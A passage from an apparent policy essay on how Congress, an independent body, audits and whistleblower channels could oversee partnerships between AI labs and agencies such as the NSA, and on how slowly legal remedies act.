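Congress could also create an independent body to oversee the partnerships. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can establish and fund an authority to test and potentially license the most advanced models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to block major decisions, such as training a new model. It also calls for specialized audits, protected channels for whistleblowers, and pauses that technical staff or leaders could start.

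Those safeguards are meant for a single, centralized project, but a voluntary partnership could adopt the audits and whistleblower channels and leave out the power to block training. The body could check whether the NSA used a lab's confidential information only as agreed, and courts could order the agency to stop any other use.

Oversight can be too slow to help. A California judge blocked several measures against Anthropic within a month, but another designation was still in force more than eight months after the Pentagon issued it. A lab with a right to appeal may still lose a launch, a major customer or the chance to stop an intruder before anyone rules on its case.
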